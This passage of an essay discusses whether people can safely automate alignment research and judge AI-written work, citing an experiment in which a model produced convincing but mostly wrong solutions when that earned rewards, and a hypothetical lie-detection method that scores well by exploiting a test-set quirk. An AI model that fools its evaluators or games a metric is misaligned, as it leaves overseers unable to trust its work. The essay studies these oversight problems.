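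The numbers in the counting argument are guesses, and a generator's choice among persuasive pages depends on how people train it, so it isn't random. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the same model wrote convincing solutions that were mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on which kind earned it rewards. An answer key pushed it towards the truth. The counting argument shows that something has to replace the key, but it doesn't rule out a replacement. One commenter suggests training models to imitate existing research instead of seeking approval, which removes the incentive to fool anyone and might still speed up the work.

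The thread ends closer to agreement on which fields are easy to evaluate. In mathematics, physics and computer science, a reader can often recognise good work that she couldn't have done. One commenter puts alignment research somewhere in the middle, with some parts much easier to evaluate than others. A critic thinks the easy fields all have exact definitions, and that alignment has none yet. The first commenter replies that a good definition is itself easier to recognise than to invent.

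A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, treats "conceptual alignment research" as a separate part of the problem. It proposes first doing a huge amount of other alignment research to help automate the conceptual kind safely. The essay gives this approach "a real shot" at succeeding but considers failure plausible.

### AI-written research in 2026

In two studies from the summer of 2026, people did evaluate such work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

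The reviewers could reject work even though nobody had a formal specification of a good answer. They had also worked on the same questions themselves, so they were about as well placed to judge as any reviewer could be. An overseer who needs a certificate lacks that advantage, because she couldn't have done the work herself. Two rejections also don't show how often such reviewers would accept a bad paper. To measure that, somebody would have to send them convincing papers with known flaws, as Leike proposed, and count how many they accepted.

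In August, Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers whose work it scored on measurable outcomes rather than by judging prose. An evaluator can then run a method and check the result without following the reasoning that produced the method or being able to invent it herself.

When proposals are judged by a score, the score becomes the specification and can be flawed like any other. Suppose researchers want a way to detect when a model is lying, and they score each method by how many lies it catches in a test set. A method could score well by picking up a quirk in how the test lies were written. Fresh examples might expose this, but they would also have to include the kinds of lies that people most need to catch, and nobody may know how to label those. A high score is good evidence that a method does well on the test, but the method may still miss the lies that matter most. If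 a proposal is about systems that don't exist yet, there may be nothing to measure, and the overseer has to go back to reading the argument.
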